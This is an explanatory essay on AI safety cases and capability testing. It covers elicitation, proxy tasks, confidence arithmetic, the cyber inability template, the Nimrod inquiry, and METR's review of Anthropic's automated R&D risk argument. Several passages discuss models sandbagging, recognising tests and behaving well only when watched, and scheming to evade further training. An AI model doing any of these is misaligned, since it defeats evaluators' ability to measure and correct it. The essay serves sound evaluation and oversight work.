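Tests of dangerous ability depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If they give a capable model one short attempt without tools, it may fail just as an incapable model would, and the developer will record a pass. The same happens if the model refuses the task and the testers count the refusal as inability. In a checklist for people who write safety cases, Barrett and colleagues advise them to reconsider their confidence in a test if comparable tests have missed abilities before. Readers can judge the effort if the developer states how many attempts the model had, how much computing time and which tools it used, and whether the testers had removed its tendency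 to refuse. Readers learn even more from how the score changed as the testers tried harder. If it was still rising when they stopped, the model can probably do more than the published score suggests.

A test is *saturated* when almost every model gets the top score. The ceiling score in *Humanity's First Exam* is saturated for the top five models, which all reached 100%, but their floor scores span twelve points. A safeguard test has the same defect if it consists of crudely worded requests that every recent model refuses, including models whose safeguards users can easily get past by rewording the request. Another set of refusals then has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The developer can answer this doubt by publishing the scores of older or less protected models on the same test. If a model solves every task in a test of hacking ability, the developer can no longer cite that test as evidence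 that the model cannot hack, and the score does not show how much more it could do.

Many tests use *proxy tasks*, which stand in for a harm that nobody can safely stage. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In the template that Barrett and colleagues used, the measured claim is that the model did not score above an apprentice-level baseline on a set of tasks about software vulnerabilities. Anyone with the results can be certain of that, but whether the model would help a real attacker needs a separate argument.

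A model that fails at a proxy task easier than the real attack would probably fail at the attack too, but a dangerous model can fail a proxy that is harder than the attack. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can lead developers to choose proxies that are too hard, and suggest switching to easier ones. An outsider needs to see sample tasks and the developer's reasons for thinking a model that fails them would also fail at the real attack. Results on the same tasks from people whose practical skill is already known would make those reasons easier to check.

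A developer may also change the system after testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether a program's output is correct. Engineers had checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of a system, but the requirements had since changed "a little", and the old checks gave no information about how the oracle would handle the new requirements. Without further evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby put the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure at zero. Developers of AI models change filters, instructions and connected tools as well as the models themselves, and any of these changes might affect whether a dangerous request succeeds. A useful report identifies the exact version tested and lists what changed before release and which tests the developer repeated afterwards. If the developer repeated none, the report should explain why the changes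 could not have affected the result.

Finally, a model may be able to tell a test from real use, a limitation that Anthropic admits in its August 2026 risk report. If an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it will pass almost as often as a safe one. More trials of the same kind do not help, because even three million clean results would show only how the model behaves when tested. To judge how serious this is, outsiders would need to know how the developer checked whether the model recognised tests, how often it found signs that the model had, how closely the tests resembled ordinary use, and whether the model behaved the same way in monitored real use. Some doubt would remain even then, because the developer can count only the cases it detects.

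Once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test loses its value. Google dealt with this by publishing 112 of its 544 questions and keeping the other 432 private. Developers could do the same with safety tests if they also describe how the hidden questions differ from the public ones. For tests about weapons, even a sample may be too dangerous to publish, in which case only a reviewer with confidential access could judge the questions.

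### One number for a whole argument

A safety claim usually rests on many tests and steps of reasoning, and an executive deciding on a release may want a single figure for how far to trust it. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate one for a small part of their cyberattack argument. The claim was that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its model offline: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off.

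The argument for this claim has seven components: evidence for each of the three stages, an assumption behind each piece of evidence, and an assumption that the stages follow one another without delay. The researchers first gave the components illustrative probabilities, including 60% for detection within a day. Multiplying all seven gave an overall confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, gave a result below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

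They then worked backwards from a target of 95% overall confidence. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs about 99.3% confidence, because seven factors of 0.993 multiply to roughly 0.95. The researchers thought reaching this would be extremely hard. One component is a forecast that executives would switch off the model within a day, despite the cost. A full safety case has many more components, and with seventy, each would need about 99.93%.

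The multiplication assumes that the components are independent, which Barrett and colleagues admit is not quite true, since the same teams and budgets may support all three stages. If the seven doubts always came true together or not at all, 95% for each would be enough. The method also penalises thorough work, because every extra component with any doubt lowers the total.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods but stopped recommending them for general use in December 2025. They wrote that the results were always very low and took little account of the actual argument. Their new method uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several supports. Two different checks for the same problem, such as testing a program and analysing its code, can now raise confidence above what either would give alone. The change helps less with the seven-day claim, because all three stages have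 to succeed. The 99.3% figure is therefore a fair warning about long chains of necessary steps, but it does not show that high confidence is impossible for every safety case.

Obtaining the probabilities is a harder problem. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, surveyed five ways of expressing confidence and found none that suited every use. Where measurements were unavailable, the methods relied on expert judgement. In one exercise he describes, twelve experts estimated how likely a sample system was to fail. Three gave a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine appeared to differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Some engineers avoid probabilities and count resolved doubts instead, as in "three of four", but Graydon points out that this count can be high even when nobody has noticed the most serious doubt.

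Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was well behind the frontier by then. The copies played 40 expert roles and revised their forecasts over up to five rounds. On 100 questions with known answers, their probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the forecasting website Metaculus. The researchers then asked the copies about eight doubts about the cyberattack argument. They put seven at between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models might scheme to get around further training, at 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model share its gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

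Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, noted that a method that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable. The two NASA researchers examined twelve proposed techniques and found cases in which nine gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example the researchers could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for the purpose.

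In one of Graydon and Holloway's cases, a safety argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them is almost worthless. This lowers the calculated support for the claim that the system is safe only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counts as acceptable. When they describe nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the support drops to 0.08. A company using this technique could therefore make an unacceptable safety case appear acceptable by dividing its hazards more finely. Another technique gave 90% confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete, and 86% when the assessor was almost certain that it was incomplete.

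Graydon and Holloway object to these uses of probability theory, not to the theory itself. They argue that nobody had shown the uses to be trustworthy, and conclude that there is "no plausible justification" for relying on them to decide which critical systems to deploy. An unreliable number may also do more harm than an unreliable opinion, because people tend to trust its apparent precision. Many practitioners seem to agree. According to Barrett and colleagues, the interview study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) found that thirteen of nineteen practitioners viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

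Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They concede that numbers misled people in the Challenger disaster, when managers relied on risk estimates that were too low despite their engineers' serious worries about the seals. In their approach, assessors use numbers only after checking the logic of an argument and searching for doubts. They say their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, which would remove an important objection. Graydon and Holloway also ask for evidence that different assessors get similar results, that different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. No one can yet check the last of these for AI catastrophes, because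 none have happened.

For now, an overall percentage from an AI developer mainly summarises the developer's own judgement. It becomes more useful if the developer publishes the figure for each component, because readers can then replace the ones they doubt. In the seven-part argument, a reader who accepts 99.3% for six components but thinks detection within a day is only 60% likely would lower the total from 95% to 57%.

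## How a safety case argues, and how it can mislead

A reader can replace one doubtful figure in a safety argument only if the developer has written out all the steps. Engineers usually lay out these steps in a diagram. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE).

A CAE diagram starts from a claim too broad for any single test to settle, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". The writer divides it into narrower claims, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough to check against evidence, such as a test result, a company record, an expert's opinion or an outside review. In this notation, an *argument* is the link between a claim and the narrower claims below it, including the reason they are enough to establish it.

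One common link is *decomposition*, which splits a claim into parts. For example, a writer may conclude that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk because it adds no unacceptable risk of phishing, malware or break-ins. This assumes that no other kind of attack matters and that three tolerable risks do not add up to an intolerable one. Another link is *substitution*, which replaces a claim that is hard to test with one that is easier to test. For example, a writer may replace "the model is bad at finding flaws in real software" with "the model fails this set of exercises", which assumes that the exercises resemble real software. Writers put such assumptions beside the link as *side-claims*, where readers can see them.

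If C is the claim, S1 to Sn are the narrower claims and X is the side-claim, a complete link has this form:

(S1 and S2 and … and Sn and X) → C

Anyone who rejects C must reject at least one item to the left of the arrow, so the two sides can argue about that item instead of about whether the model is "safe". The side-claim is often the weakest item because it depends on judgement, while test results may support the narrower claims.

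Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) serves the same purpose, but its diagrams use goals, strategies and solutions in place of claims, arguments and evidence. They also have separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

### From a risk model to a test score

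Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI institute, based their template on *inability*, meaning that even without safeguards, the model is not capable enough to add much to cyber risk. A developer could instead argue from *control*, meaning that safeguards prevent the harm, or from *trustworthiness*, meaning that the model could do harm but reliably will not. The researchers chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of the three. Buhl and colleagues also used it in their sketch of a safety case, but said they did not claim the result would be sufficient or sound.

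The template's top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to a numerical limit. They divide the claim by type of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and develop only the part about cyberattacks. The parts don't establish the whole claim if the developer has left out a type of risk.

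The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every possible attack by definition. A developer can't test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if it finds one, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues warn that an attack could do its damage before anyone notices, and that the developer might leave the model running because it has strong commercial reasons to do so. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot switch the model off.

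For conventional attacks, the developer writes *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. "Helps" means that, with the AI, the non-expert would perform as well as someone in the next tier of skill, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer concentrates on the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

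That reasoning depends on machines finding the same things hard as people do. Models made mistakes on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, so a model might also fail at a beginner's task and succeed at part of an expert's. Goemans and colleagues also point out that governments keep some methods of attack secret. They suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities to learn about them.

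The next step replaces the risk model with proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, for instance by identifying the file and then the lines of code that contain one. The other set tests whether it can exploit them. Marking is easy because the solver either finds the string or does not.

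A developer can't interpret a model's score without knowing how people would score on the same exercises. Ideally, it gives the exercises to non-experts and apprentices who can use only internet search for help, and sets its thresholds from their results. Expert estimates are a weaker substitute for these trials, though volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. Evaluators under pressure to release the model may also pick exercises it does badly on. Even if they choose honestly, two skills that look harmless when scored separately may be dangerous together.

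The developer then tests the model by letting it attempt the exercises alone, letting it work with occasional hints from an evaluator, or giving it to people and measuring how much better they do. The last method is closest to the risk model, but it is expensive. The automated methods also matter, because a skilled attacker could build the model into an agent that outperforms a person typing questions. The measured claim that Barrett and colleagues borrowed, that the model did not score above the apprentice level, is at the bottom of the diagram.

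A low score is also weak evidence of safety unless the evaluators tried hard to elicit the model's capabilities. Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to keep improving the instructions, tools and extra training until further work brings little gain. Even that might not be enough for risk models with sophisticated attackers, since a state could train the AI on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators have never seen. Conservative thresholds leave some margin for capabilities the evaluators missed.

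The model might also be *sandbagging*, deliberately doing worse than it can. In 2024 the researchers considered frontier models very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main protection is to train the model on examples of successful solutions, which should reveal any hidden ability, but they admit that this can fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model. Sandbagging has become a more pressing concern now that models may be able to recognise tests, since a model must recognise a test before it can hide its ability in it.

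The template includes three completeness claims as unsupported assumptions. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The second is that only the choice of tasks and thresholds can make the proxy tasks inadequate. The third is that only weak effort and sandbagging can lead to underestimating a model. Either of the last two could be false. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. AISI, the British institute, describes the template as a proof of concept and says a full case would also cover the developer's organisation, including its safety culture and staff training.

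Some AI models are already too capable for their developers to make the template's central claim, that the model is less capable than an apprentice. OpenAI's Astra, which meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, is one of them. The developer of such a model must instead argue from control, with evidence that the safeguards work, or from trustworthiness, with evidence that the model will not misuse its capabilities.

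### Rebutting and undercutting doubts

Goemans and colleagues add possible failures to the diagram as *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a visitor concludes that a wall is red because it looks red. If the owner says the wall is white, that is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false. If the visitor instead notices a red lamp shining on the wall, that is an *undercutting* defeater, because the wall may still be red but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

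A developer might claim, after testing a model, that it cannot help non-experts find software flaws. If a non-expert has found several with the model's help, the claim is rebutted and the developer should withdraw it. Learning that the evaluators gave the model only one attempt at each exercise would instead undercut the claim, because the test would no longer support it. Readers should then return to whatever they believed before the test, and the developer can repair the argument by testing again. Replying that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous does not address an undercutting doubt, which is about the evidence for the claim.

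All the defeaters in the template are undercutting. The researchers suggest responses to some, but for others they say only that a comprehensive safety case should include an answer. A developer that copied the diagram would list weaknesses without having dealt with them.

Critics can also write a *counter-case*, a complete argument for the opposite conclusion. Its top claim might be that the model does pose an unacceptable cyber risk, and its author would look for the risk model, tests and incidents that best support this. A counter-case can reveal dangers that reviewers miss when they consider each doubt separately. For example, a reviewer might think it tolerable that evaluators missed a little of the model's ability, that the apprentice threshold was slightly too high, or that monitoring would take a few days to detect an attack. Together, these flaws may allow an attack that the model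 can carry out and that ends before the company reacts. The counter-case should be written by someone outside the developer, or at least by someone whose job does not depend on the release.

*Eliminative argumentation*, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed, makes the search for doubts the main method. The writer lists every reason why a claim might be false and tries to eliminate each one with evidence. Doubts about the evidence go on the list too. The writer then reports how many of the doubts have been resolved, for example seven of nine. This means that two known reasons for doubt remain, and a reader can ask what they are. It does not mean that the claim has a 78% probability of being true.

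The count leaves out any doubt that nobody raised, as Graydon warned. It also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, and it doesn't show whether the writer resolved a doubt properly or just marked it resolved. A developer could add twenty easy doubts, resolve them all and report 27 of 29 instead of seven of nine, with the two that matter still open. The list of doubts is therefore far more useful to an outsider than the total.

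### The Nimrod safety case

XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over southern Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, described its last minutes in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The crew followed their drills and turned for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first fire warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a compartment of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

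Fuel had touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, though it may have leaked from a coupling. The manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. By then, fuel and a source of ignition were close together. The danger had been in the design for years, and a safety case is meant to find such dangers before they kill anyone.

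BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and finished in March 2005, according to the passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In his scathing report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that if the three organisations had done the work with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

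The hot pipe was on the list of hazards, as H73. BAE Systems had not properly assessed it and left it "open" and "unclassified". When the company handed over its work in 2004, 40% of all the hazards were still open. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives deliberately did not tell the ministry how many remained open. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Army Technology reported that Baber, who had led the ministry's team, later conceded that it had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

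The safety case also contained plain errors of fact. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the regulator that the government set up after the inquiry, describes several:

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
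| Insulation kept the pipes' surfaces cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

BAE Systems responded to the inquiry by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The claim has some merit, since most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, and Haddon-Cave could only rank the possible sources of fuel. But the compartment lacked a fire suppression system regardless of where the fuel came from.

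Haddon-Cave traced these failures to an assumption, shared by almost everyone from the start, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case was a matter of paperwork. Approval from people who would have approved an unsafe aircraft as readily as a safe one has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it was no evidence of safety. The 30 years of flying were some evidence, but weaker than they looked, because the aircraft had lacked the permanent refuelling equipment for much of that time, and by 2006 it was older and more heavily used.

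The document had much of what an assurance needs, including a claim, a list of hazards, evidence, and reasons for most of its ratings. Regulations required it, and an outside adviser had signed it. An inspector who checked only for these features would have passed it. But some of its evidence did not describe the real aircraft, the argument was unfinished, and the adviser had not examined the document. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, could have corrected the statement about the hot pipe at once, but they had taken no part in the work, and few knew that the safety case existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

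A count of resolved doubts would at first have shown the ministry that the work was incomplete, because 40% of the hazards were still open. But the count would have improved when the ministry's team rated H73 "tolerable", although nobody had made the pipe safer. It would also never have included the most likely source of the fuel, because the safety case did not cover the danger of an overflow so close to the compartment, even though crews had seen fuel escape that way before.

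### Leveson's objection and the replies

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discusses Nimrod at length as part of a broader attack on safety cases. She takes a safety case to be an argument for why a system is safe, and objects that people who set out to show this look for evidence that supports it and explain away evidence that doesn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The same engineers might find quite different evidence if they were asked to show that the system was dangerous. Leveson also points out that hardly anyone had rigorously studied whether safety cases prevent accidents.

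Haddon-Cave had come to a similar view of safety cases in the British armed forces. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he repeated the shortcomings he had found in them. They were "self-fulfilling prophesies" that argued for safety without asking what might make an aircraft unsafe. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors examined the process instead of the content. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases in 2001.

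Writing a safety case also takes time that could be spent making the system safer. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so.

The sharpest reply to Leveson came from Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated offshore oil and gas in Britain after the Piper Alpha disaster and helped to design Australia's offshore regulator. His review, which has the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, accepts that confirmation bias is a danger but disputes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". She gave no source, and he writes that the published North Sea figures do not support it. He also thinks she relied too heavily on Nimrod, which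 he regards as a seriously flawed example, and too little on a 2003 review of research for the British safety regulator. That review found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how offshore companies identified and controlled hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way.

Wilkinson is right that Leveson needed evidence for the accident rates, but his own evidence doesn't settle the matter either. The North Sea figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory offshore, so they cannot show what changed when the requirement took effect. The 2003 review dealt with perceived benefits, and opinions in it were mixed on whether safety culture had improved. Wilkinson acknowledges that major disasters are rare and that the effect of a safety case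 is hard to separate from the effects of everything else a company does.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, because it is untrue of the method in general, but they treat confirmation bias as a credible concern. They also observe that the question of whether a method works and is worth its cost applies to every safety activity, and that nobody has answered it for most of them. This is a fair defence against anyone who would replace safety cases with another unproven method, but it is no reason to trust a particular safety case more.

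Critics and defenders largely agree that rigorous challenge would help. Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a skilled regulator that challenges each case rigorously. On Nimrod, QinetiQ had the role of challenger but did not read the reports, which shows that filling the role in name is not enough. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists reliance on the culture of regulation among the main criticisms of the method. Where the regulator is weak or absent, the main protection against bias is missing.

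Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, keep them short and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers he consulted, recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" and stating where more work was needed, instead of arguing that "the system is safe". Kelly had separately warned against the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final, when their only choices are an expensive redesign or an excuse. Engineers can avoid this by starting the safety case early, while they can still change the design in response to it.

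None of these measures removes confirmation bias completely. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of it. Diagrams may make the problem worse. Haddon-Cave, who had seen GSN charts several yards long, warned that people find "a false comfort in complexity". Even so, in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

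### Safety engineers on the AI sketches

Habli and his co-authors rejected the objection that safety cases in older industries come only at the end. Habli, with Feakins and Morgan, later made the same objection to AI safety cases. The two positions are consistent because most of the AI proposals leave out the earlier stages that other industries include.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template itself for attaching evidence directly to its claim that novel cyberattacks pose no unacceptable risk, with no argument connecting the two. The evidence is that the developer will monitor for new attacks, revise its safety case and be able to switch the model off. This establishes the claim only if the developer would notice and respond before the harm became unacceptable, and one of the template's own defeaters calls that into question. The seven-day claim that Barrett and colleagues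 examined supplies part of the argument by specifying how fast the developer would act, but someone would still have to show that seven days is fast enough.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize the choice of dangers. Clymer and colleagues build their safety cases around preventing catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Safety engineers start from a *hazard*, any potential source of harm, and then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars. Under the engineers' approach, it is a hazard from the start, and the developer has to record and address it.

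Under their alternative, the developer first tries to eliminate each hazard. If that is impossible, the developer reduces its likelihood or severity, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For biological weapons, the developer would first look at the dangerous material in the training data, then train the model to refuse requests for help, then add safeguards against the requests that still get through. Moonshot did something similar when it removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. A safety case that covers only the release decision could report the model's final hacking score but omit both that removal and the question of whether the company could have removed more.

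Defenders of the template have a reasonable answer. Goemans and colleagues say that it covers only the decision to release a model, and they expect other decisions, such as whether to begin training, to have their own safety cases. Tests of the finished product may also have to count for more in AI than in aviation, because aircraft engineers design each part for a purpose and can calculate much of its behaviour in advance, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to be hard to apply to frontier AI. Their worked example covers two hazards and takes its evidence from published research rather than a real product, so it does not yet show that their approach would produce a stronger case for an actual model.

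Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, a counter-case that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was a safety case under a better name, so the ministry's decision is no evidence against using a counter-case. A counter-case is meant to reduce the confirmation bias that Habli himself takes seriously.

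### Safety cases when progress is fast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers will write strong safety cases if AI advances quickly. To give high assurance about a very powerful model, a company would have to show that even a well-resourced state could not steal it, and that the model was not scheming, meaning hiding its own aims while behaving well in tests. Greenblatt expects both problems to take longer to solve than the few years that may be available. He also doubts that a company that failed to make its case would stop while its competitors carried on. On this view, perfecting safety cases prepares for a world in which companies are far more patient than they are likely to be. Greenblatt would rather they published risk reports that set out the evidence of danger. Feakins and colleagues also recount his argument that writing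 a safety case has bad "epistemic effects", because it puts researchers in the position of arguing for a conclusion.

Events so far have largely supported his view. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which do not have to conclude that a model is safe enough. The inability template appeared in November 2024, and less than two years later OpenAI had a model to which the template's main argument could not apply.

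The best reply is to accept the forecast and still ask companies to attempt the argument. If a developer cannot show that its model is secure against theft, the diagram will contain a claim with no support beneath it, and a government or the public needs to know about that gap. A risk report without this structure can present a lot of evidence while leaving readers unaware of what is missing. Feakins and colleagues add that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases made only for release, which they criticize too. A developer can also argue for a narrower claim than the safety of the whole model, such as that its filters stop a certain kind of misuse.

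This reply works only if developers publish their failed attempts. BAE Systems had recorded its open hazards but did not tell its customer how many there were. If a company can't release its product without a finished safety case, its staff have the same reason to mark the last hazards as closed without resolving them. Dropping that requirement would give them less reason to hide the gaps, but the safety case could then no longer block a release.

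## An outside review of one developer's risk argument

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report of more than a hundred pages. About five of those pages set out an argument, short enough to check in full, that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR, which had already reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, reviewed those pages over seven weeks and published its findings in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

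### The argument in five steps

Anthropic worries that if AI did most of the R&D in a field such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself, progress could become fast enough to upset the balance of power between or within countries. It also worries that models with dangerous goals could turn the new technology against people, and that faster AI research could bring on every other risk from AI sooner. Anthropic writes that the value at stake could be a multiple of that in any other danger the report covers.

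The argument that this is not yet a serious risk has five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's most capable model, so if it cannot automate R&D, the company's other models can't either.
2. Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. A model that cannot do that job is far from automating all of Anthropic's AI research.
4. AI research is an "early proxy" for other fields, so a model that cannot automate it cannot automate them.
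5. A model that cannot fully automate R&D poses little risk of this kind.

Anthropic gives evidence for its claim about entry-level researchers but mostly just states the rest. Its boldest step is from AI research to all other fields. Anthropic says it understands AI research best, which is a good reason to look there first but doesn't show that automation will reach other fields later. A model might learn to find security flaws, where a program can check each answer in seconds, well before it can decide which AI experiments are worth running.

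Anthropic also says the model's limits are enough to consider the risk from automated R&D "low for the time being", but then rates it "very low". Those are different ratings in Anthropic's report, which rates the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low". It rates the other two risks it covers, sabotage by AI models and known chemical and biological weapons, "very low but not negligible". Automated R&D therefore has the most favourable rating of the four, and its argument is the shortest.

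### The survey of sixteen staff

By February, Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave much support to the claim that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The model was at or near the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that it matched such a researcher. With an experimental set of tools, it sped up a piece of code 427-fold. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model fell just short of the pass mark on a set of hard software problems, solving 21.24 of 45 on average, but Anthropic used that test to check for a lower level of ability.

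The company therefore relied mainly on the opinions of its staff. It asked sixteen of them whether the model was more than 50% likely to be able to serve as a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools and software around it. The Risk Report gives the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

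Anthropic's system card for the model, also public, gives more detail. Eleven people first answered that replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely with the improvements, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those last five again. Several had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report mentions neither their first answers nor the second round of questions.

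Anthropic sensibly asked people about contradictory answers, but did so in only one direction. Suppose eight of sixteen people think replacement likely and eight think it unlikely, and two in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count is still eight to eight, because the errors cancel out. If the company questions only those who answered "likely", it corrects two errors and leaves the other two, and the count becomes six "likely" to ten "unlikely".

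METR learned more from the survey questions, which Anthropic shared in confidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the survey's title as "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was Anthropic's name for its next, stricter level of safeguards. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that their answers would be one of the main inputs in deciding whether the model needed those safeguards. The decisive question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate the model's abilities.

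Anthropic also told METR that one of the five people it contacted again had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person with the others because the person was "clearly answering something different". METR considered the published sentence inaccurate. The correct result was that fifteen of the sixteen participants put the chance below 50% after the second round, and one had not directly answered.

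A missing answer matters less than the choice of answers. The lowest one available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who saw a 1% chance and a person who saw a 49% chance had to tick the same box. Suppose, as Anthropic's argument does, that a catastrophe requires full automation of R&D, and that full automation requires a model that could at least replace an entry-level researcher. Then:

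P(catastrophe) = P(replacement) × P(full automation | replacement) × P(catastrophe | full automation)

The survey could not distinguish a 40% chance of replacement from a 1% chance. If the second factor is 10% and the third is 5%, both figures invented for illustration, the chance of catastrophe is one in 500 in the first case and one in 20,000 in the second.

Anthropic could reasonably answer that replacing a junior researcher is much easier than automating all research, so the overall risk might be tiny even if replacement were quite likely. But this defence depends on how much easier it is, and the report doesn't estimate that. The system card says that Anthropic was in a "gray zone" where "the margin to the threshold is unclear".

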